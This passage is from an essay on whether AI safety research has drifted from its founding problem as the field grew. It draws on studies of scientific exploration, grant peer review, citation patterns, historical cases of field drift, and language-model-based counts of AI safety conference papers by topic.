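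The effect on breakthroughs also depends on definitions. When Hoelzemann and colleagues counted only the top 5 percent of scores as breakthroughs, the difference shrank to 2.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The same happened when they ended the early period in 1995. The effect on exploration was much more robust. After an early medium find, scientists looked at about a fifth fewer new genes per paper. In the yearly data, the drop began right after the discovery, with no sign of a decline beforehand.

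Narrowing the search would have been reasonable if there was nothing better to find, but Hoelzemann and colleagues found that exploration also fell for diseases closely related to one with a known breakthrough, where a good target was more likely to exist. When they kept only diseases that had a breakthrough by 2019, however, the estimated delay was about nine months and no longer statistically significant. So there is good evidence that an early success narrows the search, but weaker evidence that this made scientists miss many breakthroughs.

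Competition between scientists appeared to help. Among the diseases with the fewest scientists, a medium gene lowered the chance of a breakthrough by about 17 percentage points, compared with 4 among those with the most. But the 4-point estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be just as large for the diseases with the most scientists. The game provides better evidence about competition, because moderate rivalry weakened the effect there and extreme rivalry removed it.

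### Do reviewers mark down new ideas?

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school asked for ideas about endocrine-related disease and received 150 short proposals. Researchers from its faculty, 142 in all, each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Reviewers and applicants did not know each other's identities.

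To measure novelty, a professional librarian gave each proposal standard keywords. Boudreau and colleagues then counted how many of the proposal's possible keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of some 21 million biomedical articles. The expected score was 2.67 points lower for the most novel proposal than for the least novel. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of this penalty. Among the more conventional proposals, a little extra novelty raised the score.

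That figure comes from 689 of the 2,130 scores, those for proposals from inside the university, and it depends on adjustments for factors such as topic and the applicant's publication record. Without the adjustments, the penalty was only 0.25 points and could have been due to chance. Boudreau and colleagues randomised who read each proposal but couldn't randomise its novelty. They acknowledge that very novel ideas may be worse on average, in which case the lower scores were justified.

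Novelty in this sense is also different from being hard to measure. A proposal to run a familiar test on an unfamiliar combination of topics would count as novel, though its results might be easy to score. The founding question of AI safety is hard to score but is one of the oldest in the field, so a penalty for unusual combinations of keywords wouldn't explain why researchers left it.

Boudreau and colleagues have firmer evidence on expertise, because random assignment varied how close each reviewer's own work was to the proposal. The closest reviewers scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant reviewers did. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts notice more of a proposal's flaws. If this medical result carried over to AI safety, a panel of theorists would score a fellow theorist's proposal lower than outsiders would, even though theorists might expect outsiders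 to undervalue their work.

Later experiments give mixed evidence on how much reviewers dislike risk. In *Peer review* (2022), 605 reviewers scored an imaginary proposal based on mock comments from colleagues. Some comments pointed to a risk, such as an inexperienced applicant or a lack of pilot studies. The risks predicted the scores better than the proposal's strengths did. The reviewers' own tolerance for risk, measured by a questionnaire, didn't predict their scores, although attitudes to risk had mattered in the game about gems. Perhaps reviewers see finding risks as part of the job, whatever they would do in their own research.

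*Choose Your Moments* points the other way. In this experiment, a large sample of active biomedical researchers chose between hypothetical projects with different review scores, and they systematically preferred projects that reviewers disagreed about. Funding agencies usually average the scores. Suppose three reviewers give one proposal 7, 7 and 7, and another 10, 9 and 1. The first has the higher average and gets funded, even though two of the three reviewers thought the second was outstanding. Averaging can therefore make an agency more cautious than the scientists who advise it. The choices in the experiment were hypothetical, though, so the researchers might have been more cautious with a real budget.

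Real funding decisions appear to penalise risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied renewals of grants from the US National Institutes of Health. They measured risk in four ways, including how far a project departed from the investigator's earlier work and how much it differed from other work in the field. Riskier grants were renewed at markedly lower rates on all four measures, and the penalty was larger for new investigators. The study was observational, so risky projects may have differed from safe ones in ways the controls missed.

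*Bias in Grant Peer Review* (Bento, 2025), a registered trial, tests whether a different form would make reviewers less cautious. Three reviewers of each proposal use the standard form. A fourth first lists the possible outcomes, rates the value of each from 0 to 10 and estimates its probability. The proposal's expected value is the sum of each outcome's value times its probability. A 20 percent chance of an outcome worth 10 therefore scores 2, slightly more than a 90 percent chance of an outcome worth 2, which scores 1.8. A reviewer who gives only an overall grade might well prefer the safer project. The plan covers 532 reviewer-proposal pairs, and the registry entry of October 2025 lists no results yet. The last reviewer to join always gets the new form, which is a weakness because people who respond late may judge differently from those who respond early.

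### Applying the results to AI safety

None of these studies tests whether growth causes drift. Every group in the game had five players. In the genetics data, the closest measure of field size is the number of scientists working on a disease, and an early success did, if anything, less harm where that number was higher. Azoulay and Greenblatt's result suggests one way growth could matter. A fast-growing field has a large share of new investigators, and they were penalized more for taking risks. If the same holds in AI safety, growth would push the average researcher toward less risky topics even if reviewers' standards stayed the same.

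The other difficulty is that players in the game always found out what they had picked. Suppose instead that nobody learns what a new mountain held until the game is over. With gems worth €1, €6 and €11, a new mountain is worth €4 on average, less than the €6 for the known ruby. Players can no longer learn anything useful by exploring, so the group does best if everyone takes the ruby twice, and crowding is no longer a mistake.

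Exploring blind would pay only if a diamond were worth more than €21. Theorists who think human survival depends on their problem may value an answer highly enough to justify exploring blind, but that is a separate argument, which the experiment doesn't test.

The ruby also makes measurable topics look better than they are, because its value is certain. A safety researcher who builds a benchmark can be fairly sure of publishing a paper, but may know no more than a theorist about whether the work will prevent harm, and in that respect both have picked a closed mountain. Hoelzemann and colleagues suggest that their results could be starker if the early information were biased or imprecise.

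If nobody can see the outcome, researchers' rewards depend on what reviewers and employers think of the work. The studies of reviewers may therefore be more relevant to AI safety than the game is. A funder could repeat Boudreau and colleagues' experiment by randomly assigning theoretical proposals to theorists and to people who build benchmarks, then comparing the scores. That would show whether the choice of reviewers shifts money between topics, but not which group was right. Boudreau and colleagues point out that the quality of a proposal is hard to establish even after the research is done.

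How far the game applies to AI safety depends partly on whether future systems will resemble present ones. If they do, as empirical safety researchers expect, each new model lets researchers test whether last year's methods still work. The game is then a fair analogy, and researchers could settle on a method that works moderately well and miss a better one. If safety properties instead fail suddenly, as some theorists expect, researchers will get the most important result too late to choose another method.

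## What happened in other sciences as they grew

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied how growth affects a field by examining whether researchers in large fields cite differently from those in small ones. They analysed 90.6 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014, using the Web of Science, a database that sorts papers into 241 subjects, such as oncology and applied physics. They measured the size of a field by the number of papers in that subject in a given year.

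### Citations in large fields

They do. In large fields, a small group of famous papers gets much more of the attention. These are the figures for electrical and electronic engineering as it grew:

| Papers per year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
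| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The most-cited papers also tend to keep their rank for longer in larger fields. Chu and Evans ranked the 50 most-cited papers in each field and compared the ranking with the next year's. The correlation, which would be 1 if the order never changed, was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

Chu and Evans offer two explanations. First, readers who can't keep up judge a new paper by how it relates to work they already know, so authors tie their papers to famous ones. Second, when new ideas arrive too fast, they compete for attention and none spreads through the whole field. Chu and Evans compare this to dropping sand on a pile so quickly that small avalanches interfere with each other and none grows large.

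Chu and Evans also measured disruption, which is high when later researchers cite a paper without citing the work it built on. About 8.8 percent of papers passed a high threshold for disruption in fields with 1,000 papers a year, 3.6 percent in fields with 10,000 and 0.6 percent in fields with 100,000. They see this as a sign that progress may be slowing. But the percentages work out to about 88, 360 and 600 papers a year, so the number of disruptive papers was still higher in larger fields, even though they were diluted. The increase was small relative to the growth, since a hundred times as many papers included only about seven times as many disruptive ones.

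Even that comparison may make large fields look worse than they are. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) criticises a different study of declining disruption, but its point applies here too. Reference lists have grown longer over the decades, and this alone pushes the index toward zero. Chu and Evans combined years from different decades, so longer reference lists probably explain some of the apparent fall in disruption.

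The results on famous papers don't depend on that index, but other work complicates them. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) reports a simulation in which the literature grew from 200 to 800 papers while the number of papers a researcher could read stayed at 120. As in Chu and Evans's study, citations became more unequal, but turnover in citations rose by 26 percent instead of falling. So limited reading time alone may not keep the same papers most cited. *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900-2007* (2008) found that citations became less concentrated over a century in which science grew enormously, which is hard to explain if growth always concentrates them.

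A field's age might also matter more than its size. Older fields tend to be larger, and they may have settled on their best ideas. Chu and Evans say in their supplement that they can't rule this out directly. When they compared each field with itself over time and allowed for the calendar year, a tenfold increase in papers raised the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. On this estimate, a hundredfold increase would raise it by 0.18, which explains a little over a third of the raw difference of 0.49 between fields with 1,000 and 100,000 papers.

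The supplement also compares newcomers with veterans. When electrical engineering was ten times larger, a citation by the same author was about two percentage points more likely to go to one of the top 0.1 percent of papers. The size of the field when the author joined it mattered far less. Veterans changed their habits as the field grew, so newcomers with different habits can't be the whole explanation. However, this result is about citations, and people may choose research topics differently from how they choose what to cite.

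None of these measures shows whether researchers moved to easier questions. A fixed set of famous papers could even keep researchers working on a founding problem, if those papers introduced it. Other famous papers don't pose a question. The same article has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, and it describes a way to measure small quantities of protein. Chu and Evans concede that it would still be hard to call the field stagnant.

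### AI tools and topics with plenty of data

Evans later worked with Hao, Xu and others on *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), which compared the topics of papers directly. They examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods, from early machine learning to chatbots, and had 12 experts check samples of its work. The model identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75 percent of the total.

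Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. The advantage in papers and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

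To measure the range of topics, they converted each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew samples of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its farthest paper. The typical distance was 4.63 percent shorter for AI papers than for other papers. AI papers covered a narrower range of topics in all six sciences, and in more than 70 percent of about 200 smaller fields.

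Hao and colleagues also found that scientists' use of AI on a topic depended on how much data was available, and hardly at all on the topic's popularity, earlier impact or priority for funders. According to *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science* (Zhao, 2026), the team suspects a feedback loop in which popular problems lead people to build large datasets, the datasets make AI tools attractive, and successes with those tools draw in more scientists.

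Hao and colleagues' comparison shows that AI papers as a group are slightly less varied than other papers, which is weaker than their conclusion that AI shrinks the range of topics scientists study. If a geology department with 100 people working on 50 topics hires five more who all apply neural networks to satellite images, the five are less varied than the 100, but the department still covers its 50 topics. Coverage shrinks only if AI work replaces other work, which a comparison between the two groups can't show. A language model may also rate papers that share a method as similar because their abstracts use the same words, even if their research questions differ.

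*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) found a similar concentration in a larger collection of 227 million works from 46 fields. It separated papers that used AI as a method from papers that only discussed it. The papers that used AI clustered in a few topics with close ties to computer science. They also had a higher retraction rate, except in computer science and some other fields in the physical sciences and engineering.

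AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, makes a better test because its 2021 release gave scientists a lot of new information at once. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on other proteins. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* reports that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after the release. But Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, found that experiments moved toward proteins closer to existing knowledge. Follow-up experiments on already studied proteins rose by 64 percent where AlphaFold's predictions were good enough to use for the whole protein.

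These results conflict, perhaps partly because the teams counted different things. Mohnen and Gans counted experiments that determine a protein's structure, while Hill and Stein found an increase in later research that builds on structures. A scientist who has a usable prediction for an unfamiliar protein may skip the structural experiment and study what the protein does. That choice would appear as less exploration in Mohnen and Gans's data and more in Hill and Stein's. So a tool that works best where data are plentiful won't necessarily narrow a field if it also supplies data about things nobody had looked at.

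### Well-known genes

Human geneticists have kept studying familiar genes for decades. Stoeger and colleagues (2018) trained a model on 430 properties of human genes to predict how many papers had been written about each of some 13,000 genes. Dunham (2018) reports in *Human genes*, a commentary on the study, that the predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the real numbers. Fifteen properties accounted for most of the model's accuracy. They included the length of the gene and the amount of product that cells make from it, which affect how easily a laboratory can study the gene.

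Scientists also kept studying genes they had already studied. The genes they had written about before 1991 made up 16 percent of the total but accounted for 49 percent of the papers in 2015, or about five times as many papers per gene as the rest. By then, scientists had long had the full human genome and tools that could test thousands of genes at once.

Stoeger and colleagues tested whether research was concentrated on certain genes because scientists had found the important ones first. Researchers did pay somewhat more attention to genes with stronger signs of a role in disease, but attention was far more concentrated than this could explain. This evidence is still correlational, and Hoelzemann and colleagues' comparison of diseases, described earlier, is better evidence that convenience affects the search.

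Studying familiar genes can still produce unexpected findings. As a graduate student, Dunham worked on the C4 genes, whose role in the immune system seemed well understood. Nearly 30 years later, another team showed that variation in these genes affects the risk of schizophrenia. Dunham still wants more work on neglected genes, and a US programme for neglected proteins also supports such work.

Geneticists kept studying the genes that had been convenient early on, even after new tools made the others easier to study. This is a streetlight effect without agenda drift, because they didn't abandon a founding problem for an easier one. In AI safety, a similar habit would mean that most researchers kept working on topics that suited the first chatbots after better options appeared.

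### What social psychologists measure

Social psychologists, by contrast, changed what they measure. In a 2007 article, Roy Baumeister, Kathleen Vohs and David Funder complained that psychologists seldom observe behaviour directly, even though they call their subject the science of behaviour. They reviewed four decades of a leading journal and found that studies with observed behaviour, common in the 1970s, had become rare by 2006. A psychologist in the 1970s might have staged an emergency to see who helped, while one in 2006 would more likely have described an emergency and asked people whether they would help.

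Asking people what they would do and observing what they do can give very different answers. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple and visited about 250 hotels and restaurants, only one of which turned them away. He later wrote to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and over 90 percent of those that replied said no. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple, but a researcher who had only the replies would have badly misjudged how the couple was treated.

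The change has several possible causes. Ethics committees became stricter about staging emergencies and deceiving people. Journals wanted several studies in each article, which favoured quick ones. Many psychologists also became more interested in thoughts and feelings, and asking people is a sensible way to study those. These psychologists thought the field had gained a subject, but Baumeister and his co-authors thought it was losing its core problem.

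Kai Sassenberg and Lara Ditrich (2019) studied a later change with a clearer cause. After many well-known results failed to replicate, critics demanded larger samples, because small ones give unreliable results. Sassenberg and Ditrich compared articles in social psychology journals from 2009 and 2011 with articles from 2016 and 2018. The later studies had larger samples, but more of them collected data online and relied on participants' self-reports.

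Suppose a lab has $4,000, and observing one person costs $40 while questioning one online costs $2. The lab can observe 100 people or question 2,000. If reviewers start asking for at least 300 participants, the lab can no longer afford a large enough observational study. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem again, with sample size as the part of the work that reviewers can easily check. The demand for larger samples responded to a serious fault and made studies more reliable, but it also made observational evidence more expensive to publish, and researchers produced less of it.

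Online recruitment also became cheaper and more common in those years, so the demand for larger samples may not have caused the whole change. Neither explanation requires the field to have grown.

### Artificial intelligence before it worked

The founders of artificial intelligence wanted machines with the general abilities of people. In their proposal for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, they conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. By the 1980s, most researchers were building systems that each had one narrow purpose, such as diagnosing infections or recognising speech. Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of the field, objected to this in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). He wanted researchers to aim for general systems that could learn any paid job, and to measure progress by how many of those jobs the systems could do.

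Growth doesn't explain this shift very well, because some of it happened when the field was struggling. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report for the British government arguing that AI had failed to deliver on its promises, and funders in Britain and the United States cut back. In the 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, resumed funding speech recognition, but this time it required teams to test their systems on shared data with the same scoring rules. The method spread to other parts of AI, partly in the late 1980s and 1990s, when enthusiasm for the field had collapsed again.

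The shift also came partly from what researchers had learned. The early general-purpose programs did well on puzzles but broke down on larger problems because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast, so researchers had good reason to try something narrower. Nilsson could accept all of this and still complain that they had stopped trying to put the pieces together.

Two tasks that looked narrow later led back toward the founders' goal, which makes it harder to call the narrow work a side issue. In the 1970s, speech researchers at IBM developed perplexity, a measure of how well a program predicts the next word in a sentence. Predicting the next word later became the basic training task for large language models, which can do a far wider range of jobs than any system Nilsson could have tested in 2005. In 2012, a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin in ImageNet, a contest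 in labelling photographs, and this persuaded many researchers to switch to neural networks.

This history also supports the people who ignored fashion. Geoffrey Hinton and a few others kept working on neural networks for years when most of their colleagues thought the approach was a dead end. The contest didn't produce their idea, but it eventually showed that they were right. Theorists of AI safety may be just as stubborn and just as right, but nobody has an equivalent test that could persuade their colleagues.

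### Nanotechnology gets a budget

Eric Drexler made nanotechnology famous with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He used the word for molecule-sized machines that would build things by putting atoms where they were needed. In 2000 President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinated federal research and defined the field mainly by size, from about 1 to 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Chemists who made catalysts and engineers who made coatings or transistors could meet that definition without changing what they did. Most of the money went to them, with very little for Drexler's machines.

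Few of the materials scientists had ever worked on molecular machines, so they hadn't abandoned anything, though from Drexler's point of view the field had abandoned its core problem. The label had moved to people who were already working on other things. Drexler's programme had made up most of a tiny field, and it was diluted as the field grew until it was only a tiny part.

Some of the newcomers thought Drexler's machines were impossible, and if they were right, it was sensible not to fund them. In 2001 the chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that a molecular machine's fingers would be too fat to place single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that living cells already build proteins with molecular machinery. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies concluded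 that nobody could reliably predict how well such machines would work, and recommended experiments to find out.

The government adopted its broad definition before Smalley published his argument, so his argument can't have been the reason, though other chemists had doubted Drexler earlier. Politics is at least as likely an explanation as those doubts. Drexler had warned that self-copying machines might spread out of control, and officials who wanted public support for a new programme had little reason to make such machines central to it. They also needed results to show Congress within a few years, and a better coating is much easier to show than part of a machine that doesn't work yet.

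### From ends to procedures in bioethics

In *Playing God?* (2002), the sociologist John Evans (not the James Evans of the citation studies) followed the American debate on human genetic engineering from the late 1950s to the 1990s. At first, theologians and scientists argued about ends, such as whether people should try to improve the human species at all. Later, professional bioethicists argued mainly about means, such as whether patients had consented, whether the risks were acceptable and whether access would be fair.

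Evans thinks the debate changed because its audience changed. In the 1970s the US government began to set up advisory commissions on such questions. Their members had to justify their advice to citizens of many religions, and they found it easier to apply a few widely accepted principles than to say what human life is for. Bioethicists could supply arguments based on such principles, so they gained influence while theologians lost it.

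Another explanation is that the technology had changed. Genetic engineering of people was speculation in the 1960s, so there was no patient consent to discuss. In 1990 American doctors gave gene therapy to a four-year-old girl with an immune disorder, and safety and consent became urgent questions. On this account, the debate shifted because people had learned what they needed to decide. But the commissions were at work years before that treatment, so Evans's explanation better fits at least the start of the change.

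Bioethicists had no benchmark scores to improve. It is easier to check whether someone consented than to determine the purpose of human life, but consent appealed to commissions mainly because people could agree on it. AI safety researchers who advise governments may also favor questions that officials can settle, even if they never publish a score. It is hard to say whether that would be a loss, as it is in Evans's case. Rules on consent protect patients, and a commission that tried to settle the purpose of human life would probably have achieved nothing.

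### Fields that kept their founding problem

Other fields grew and kept working on their original question. In the 1960s, only a handful of physicists were trying to detect gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. The LIGO project's 2016 paper announcing the first detection had about 1,000 authors. LIGO's first detectors had run for years without finding anything, and the US National Science Foundation had paid for better ones.

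Climate scientists have asked since the nineteenth century how much the Earth would warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 1979 a committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the likely range at 2.5 to 4 degrees. Researchers kept working on the question even though the range narrowed only modestly in 42 years, while the field grew much larger. Many newcomers studied other topics, such as crops and sea levels, but their work added to the original research rather than replacing it.

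In biology, a scored contest kept researchers working on the main problem. Every two years since 1994, teams have tried to predict protein shapes that experimenters have worked out but not yet made public. The score measures something close to what biologists originally wanted, so teams that tried to raise it were also working on that problem. Scientists have AlphaFold's predictions today because it succeeded in the 2020 contest.

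All three fields had a founding problem with an answer people would recognise, and two of them could also measure their progress. LIGO's physicists could calculate how far away their detectors could pick up a collision, even in years when they detected nothing. These cases are good evidence that growth alone doesn't cause drift, but much weaker evidence that a field could grow a hundredfold around a question like the founding one in AI safety, where people don't agree on what an answer would look like.

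### How much a few histories can prove

These histories show that drift can happen and suggest how, but they can't show how common it is. People usually hear about drift because somebody complains, as Nilsson, Drexler and Baumeister did, while articles rarely report that a field is still working on its main problem. If only 5 percent of Chu and Evans's 241 subjects had drifted, that would still be 12 fields, enough to fill a book with convincing examples. The book might look much the same if half of them had drifted. The three fields that kept their problems are also a biased sample, since they are famous partly because they succeeded.

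The people who complain that a field has drifted also tend to be the ones who define its founding problem. A materials scientist could start the history of nanotechnology in 1981, when two physicists at IBM invented a microscope that could show single atoms, and conclude that the field had stayed on course. A fairer study would choose fields at random, take each one's founding problem from documents written before the field grew, and have people who didn't know the study's purpose sort the later papers.

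Hand-picked cases are more useful for comparing explanations, because a single case can show that a supposed cause isn't necessary. AI researchers turned to scored tasks partly while their field was short of money, so this kind of drift can happen without growth. Changes in who judged the work seem to explain the shifts better than the arrival of new researchers does. In AI, nanotechnology and bioethics, the change came when a government body began to pay for the work or use its conclusions, and in social psychology the later change followed new demands about sample size. For AI safety, then, it is at least as important to know who started paying for and reviewing the research as how many people joined the field.

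## What publication counts show about AI safety research

In 2026, two teams used language models to identify AI safety papers from the titles and abstracts of tens of thousands of conference papers. Silva and Oduro covered 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 at four conferences on machine learning, three on language processing and three on ethics. The other team covered 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. The counts show which topics became more or less common at these conferences, but not why, and they leave out work published elsewhere.

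### Sorting the papers

Silva and Oduro used a model to sort each paper into one of four classes. The safety class covered work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. The ethics class covered work on AI's harms to people and groups. The reliability class covered topics such as making a narrow image classifier more robust, and the general machine learning class covered everything else.

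Extra rules covered papers on the border between safety, ethics and reliability. A paper on social bias in a chatbot was normally classified as ethics. A paper that gave general insight into how models reason counted as safety, even if it studied only a toy model. A paper on attacking a chatbot also counted as safety, but one on attacking a narrow image classifier counted as reliability.

The first pass kept 8,374 papers that might be about safety or ethics. In a second pass, a newer version of the model classified these papers by whether safety or ethics was one of their main goals or only a side note. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

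To check the results, Silva and Oduro ran samples through a model from a different family. The two models agreed 98 percent of the time on which papers to keep in the first pass. They agreed 85 percent of the time in the second pass, but much of that agreement could be chance. About 77 percent of papers passed, and two models passing papers at random at that rate would agree about 65 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.89 for the first pass and only 0.46 for the second.

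One of the two researchers then read the papers that the two models had classified differently. She agreed with the study's model in 29 of 34 cases from the second pass, but in 12 of 30 from the first. In the other 18 first-pass cases, the model had kept a paper that she would have dropped, such as one about bias in the statistical sense. Nobody checked the papers that both models had classified the same way, so the error rate for the whole count is unknown.

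The three-conference count used nearly the same four classes. Its makers published the model's reasoning for every paper but no error rates. The results are very similar:

| Year | Safety papers, ten conferences | Share of all papers | Safety papers, three conferences | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | – | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% | 101 | 1.5% |
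| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | – | – | 999 | 8.3% |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the counts were independent. The counts share three conferences, and both teams used DeepSeek models, so the same misreadings could appear in both counts.

A broader definition gives a much larger field. *Who cares about trust?*, from ETO, a project that tracks research on new technologies, puts the number of English-language articles on AI safety at about 30,000 in five years. Part of the difference is that ETO looked far beyond ten conferences, but definitions matter a great deal even at the same conferences. Silva and Oduro checked how their own model had classified 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety in their study of co-authors. The model had put only 27 percent of them under safety, with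 31 percent under reliability and 32 percent under general machine learning. For ethics papers, the two classifications matched 81 percent of the time.

### Safety and fairness both grew

Work on fairness and bias did not displace work on controlling advanced AI at these conferences, though some critics say it has done so in general. From 2020 to 2025, safety papers grew about 38-fold, from 34 to 1,282, while ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213. Fairness stayed near 40 percent of ethics papers throughout, so fairness papers almost quadrupled, from roughly 130 to roughly 490.

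The counts also give little support to the opposite complaint, that safety has pushed ethics aside. Ethics rose from 4.6 to 6.0 percent of all papers between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers outnumbered ethics papers 1,255 to 836 at the machine-learning and language conferences in 2025, but ethics researchers hadn't withdrawn to their own conferences. The share of ethics papers published at the three ethics conferences fell from 40 percent in 2020–22 to 32 percent in 2023–25. Safety may still have taken money or political attention away from ethics, which a count of papers can't measure.

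Silva and Oduro's rules could hide some movement out of safety research. If a safety researcher switched to studying bias in chatbots, her new papers would count as ethics. But fairness grew only from about 1.8 to 2.4 percent of all papers. If its share had stayed the same, there would have been about 370 fairness papers in 2025 instead of 490. Even if former safety researchers wrote all 120 extra papers, that would be less than a tenth of the number of safety papers that year.

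Safety papers could also have become more like ethics papers without changing class. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, many of which came from companies and research institutes. It measured the similarity of titles and abstracts much as Hao and colleagues did, and found that safety papers moved closer to the average ethics paper over the years.

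Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that this could be partly because AI writing tools make all scientific prose more alike. Another plausible reason is that both groups now study language models, whereas many older safety papers were about agents that learn by trial and error. Silva and Oduro's figures fit these explanations better than a change of subject. In 2020–22, 10.6 percent of safety abstracts mentioned any harm to people or social groups, and in 2023–25, 11.3 percent did. Over the six years, only 8.8 percent used the vocabulary of ethics to describe what could go wrong.

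Some standard safety topics have moved the other way, into ethics research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found ethics papers on jailbreaking (tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules) and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from).

### The mix of topics within safety

The other charge is that safety research itself moved away from its founding problem. In Silva and Oduro's data, the shares of different topics did change a lot. The numbers of papers in this table follow from their percentages:

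| Topic | Share of safety papers in 2020 | Papers | Share of safety papers in 2025 | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% | 19 | 32.5% | 417 |
| Attacks, defences, capability control and threat modelling | 18% | 6 | 60% | about 770 |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 6 | 0.6% | 8 |
| Everything else | 9% | 3 | 7% | about 90 |

Agent foundations grew from six papers in 2020 to about eight at the end of the period, but its share of safety papers fell sharply because the rest of the field grew faster. It had 37 papers over the whole period, so it averaged about six a year in between. The starting share is sensitive to errors because it rests on so few papers. If the model had wrongly classed two of the six papers from 2020 as agent foundations, the correct share would be 12 percent instead of 17.6. Silva and Oduro mark the shares as unstable for any year with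 fewer than 50 safety papers.

Agent foundations' share of papers at the ten conferences still fell between 2020 and 2025. The conferences accepted 2.9 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so agent foundations would have needed about 17 papers to keep its share. The count also can't show whether newcomers tried agent foundations and gave up or never worked on it.

Interpretability also lost share, but it grew from 19 papers to 417. Few critics would call that neglect.

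The largest gain, from 18 to 60 percent, was in work on attacks, defences, capability control and threat modelling. Silva and Oduro describe this as a shift from understanding models to attacking and constraining them. But the group also includes alignment training, which means training a model to behave as people intend. Alignment training had 398 papers over the six years, and many empirical safety researchers would call it the core of the subject. The group also includes research on whether models deceive their overseers, which theorists care about too. So the gain can't be read as a rise in side issues, whichever definition of the core problem one uses.

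Even the order in which topics took the lead depends on how the papers were sorted. In Silva and Oduro's count, interpretability was already the largest topic in 2020. In the three-conference count, adversarial robustness (making models resistant to inputs designed to fool them) was the largest from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it only in 2023. One likely reason is that Silva and Oduro classified work on the robustness of narrow image models as outside safety. They found 127 safety papers on adversarial robustness, while the other count includes 298 from fewer conferences. There were only a few dozen safety papers a year at the start, so such a rule could easily change which topic came first.

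Both counts show that agent foundations has always been a very small topic at these conferences. It accounts for 27 of the 2,328 safety papers (1.2 percent) in the three-conference count.

### Did the measurable topics win?

Attacks on chatbots are easy to score, and they became a popular research topic as the field grew. This could reflect a drift toward measurable topics, but the research also only became possible once chatbots existed, and Silva and Oduro connect the change to the spread of language models. Neither count records which topics already had benchmarks in 2020, so the counts can't show that being easy to measure caused a topic to grow.

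Older studies suggest that the imbalance began before the recent boom. For *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched databases for papers published up to 2019, adjusting their search terms until about 90 percent of a sample of the results was relevant. They found that interpretability had contributed most of the growth. Two topics they considered more long-term had stayed small: reward hacking, in which a system collects its reward without doing the task, and interruptibility, which means that people can safely switch a system off.

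An earlier boom in research on attacks against image classifiers is a better example of a measurable topic taking over. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map that groups papers by their citations and found eight groups related to safety, with 15,197 papers in all. Three of these groups were about robustness, and 72 percent of the papers in those three belonged to one group that was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

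The robustness groups had almost no papers before 2014. Then two papers, from 2014 and 2015, introduced adversarial examples. In one test, small changes to a picture of a school bus led a network to label it an ostrich. Researchers could now score a new attack or defence by counting the network's mistakes. But the discovery was also surprising and important, so many people may have joined because of what it showed about neural networks, whether or not the topic was easy to score.

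Laws can also influence what researchers study. Toner and Acharya found that European researchers came a close second to Americans in interpretability. They suggest this could be partly due to the EU's 2016 privacy law, which some lawyers read as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. If they're right, part of the growth in interpretability research came from a law rather than from ease of measurement.

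### Research on catastrophic risks

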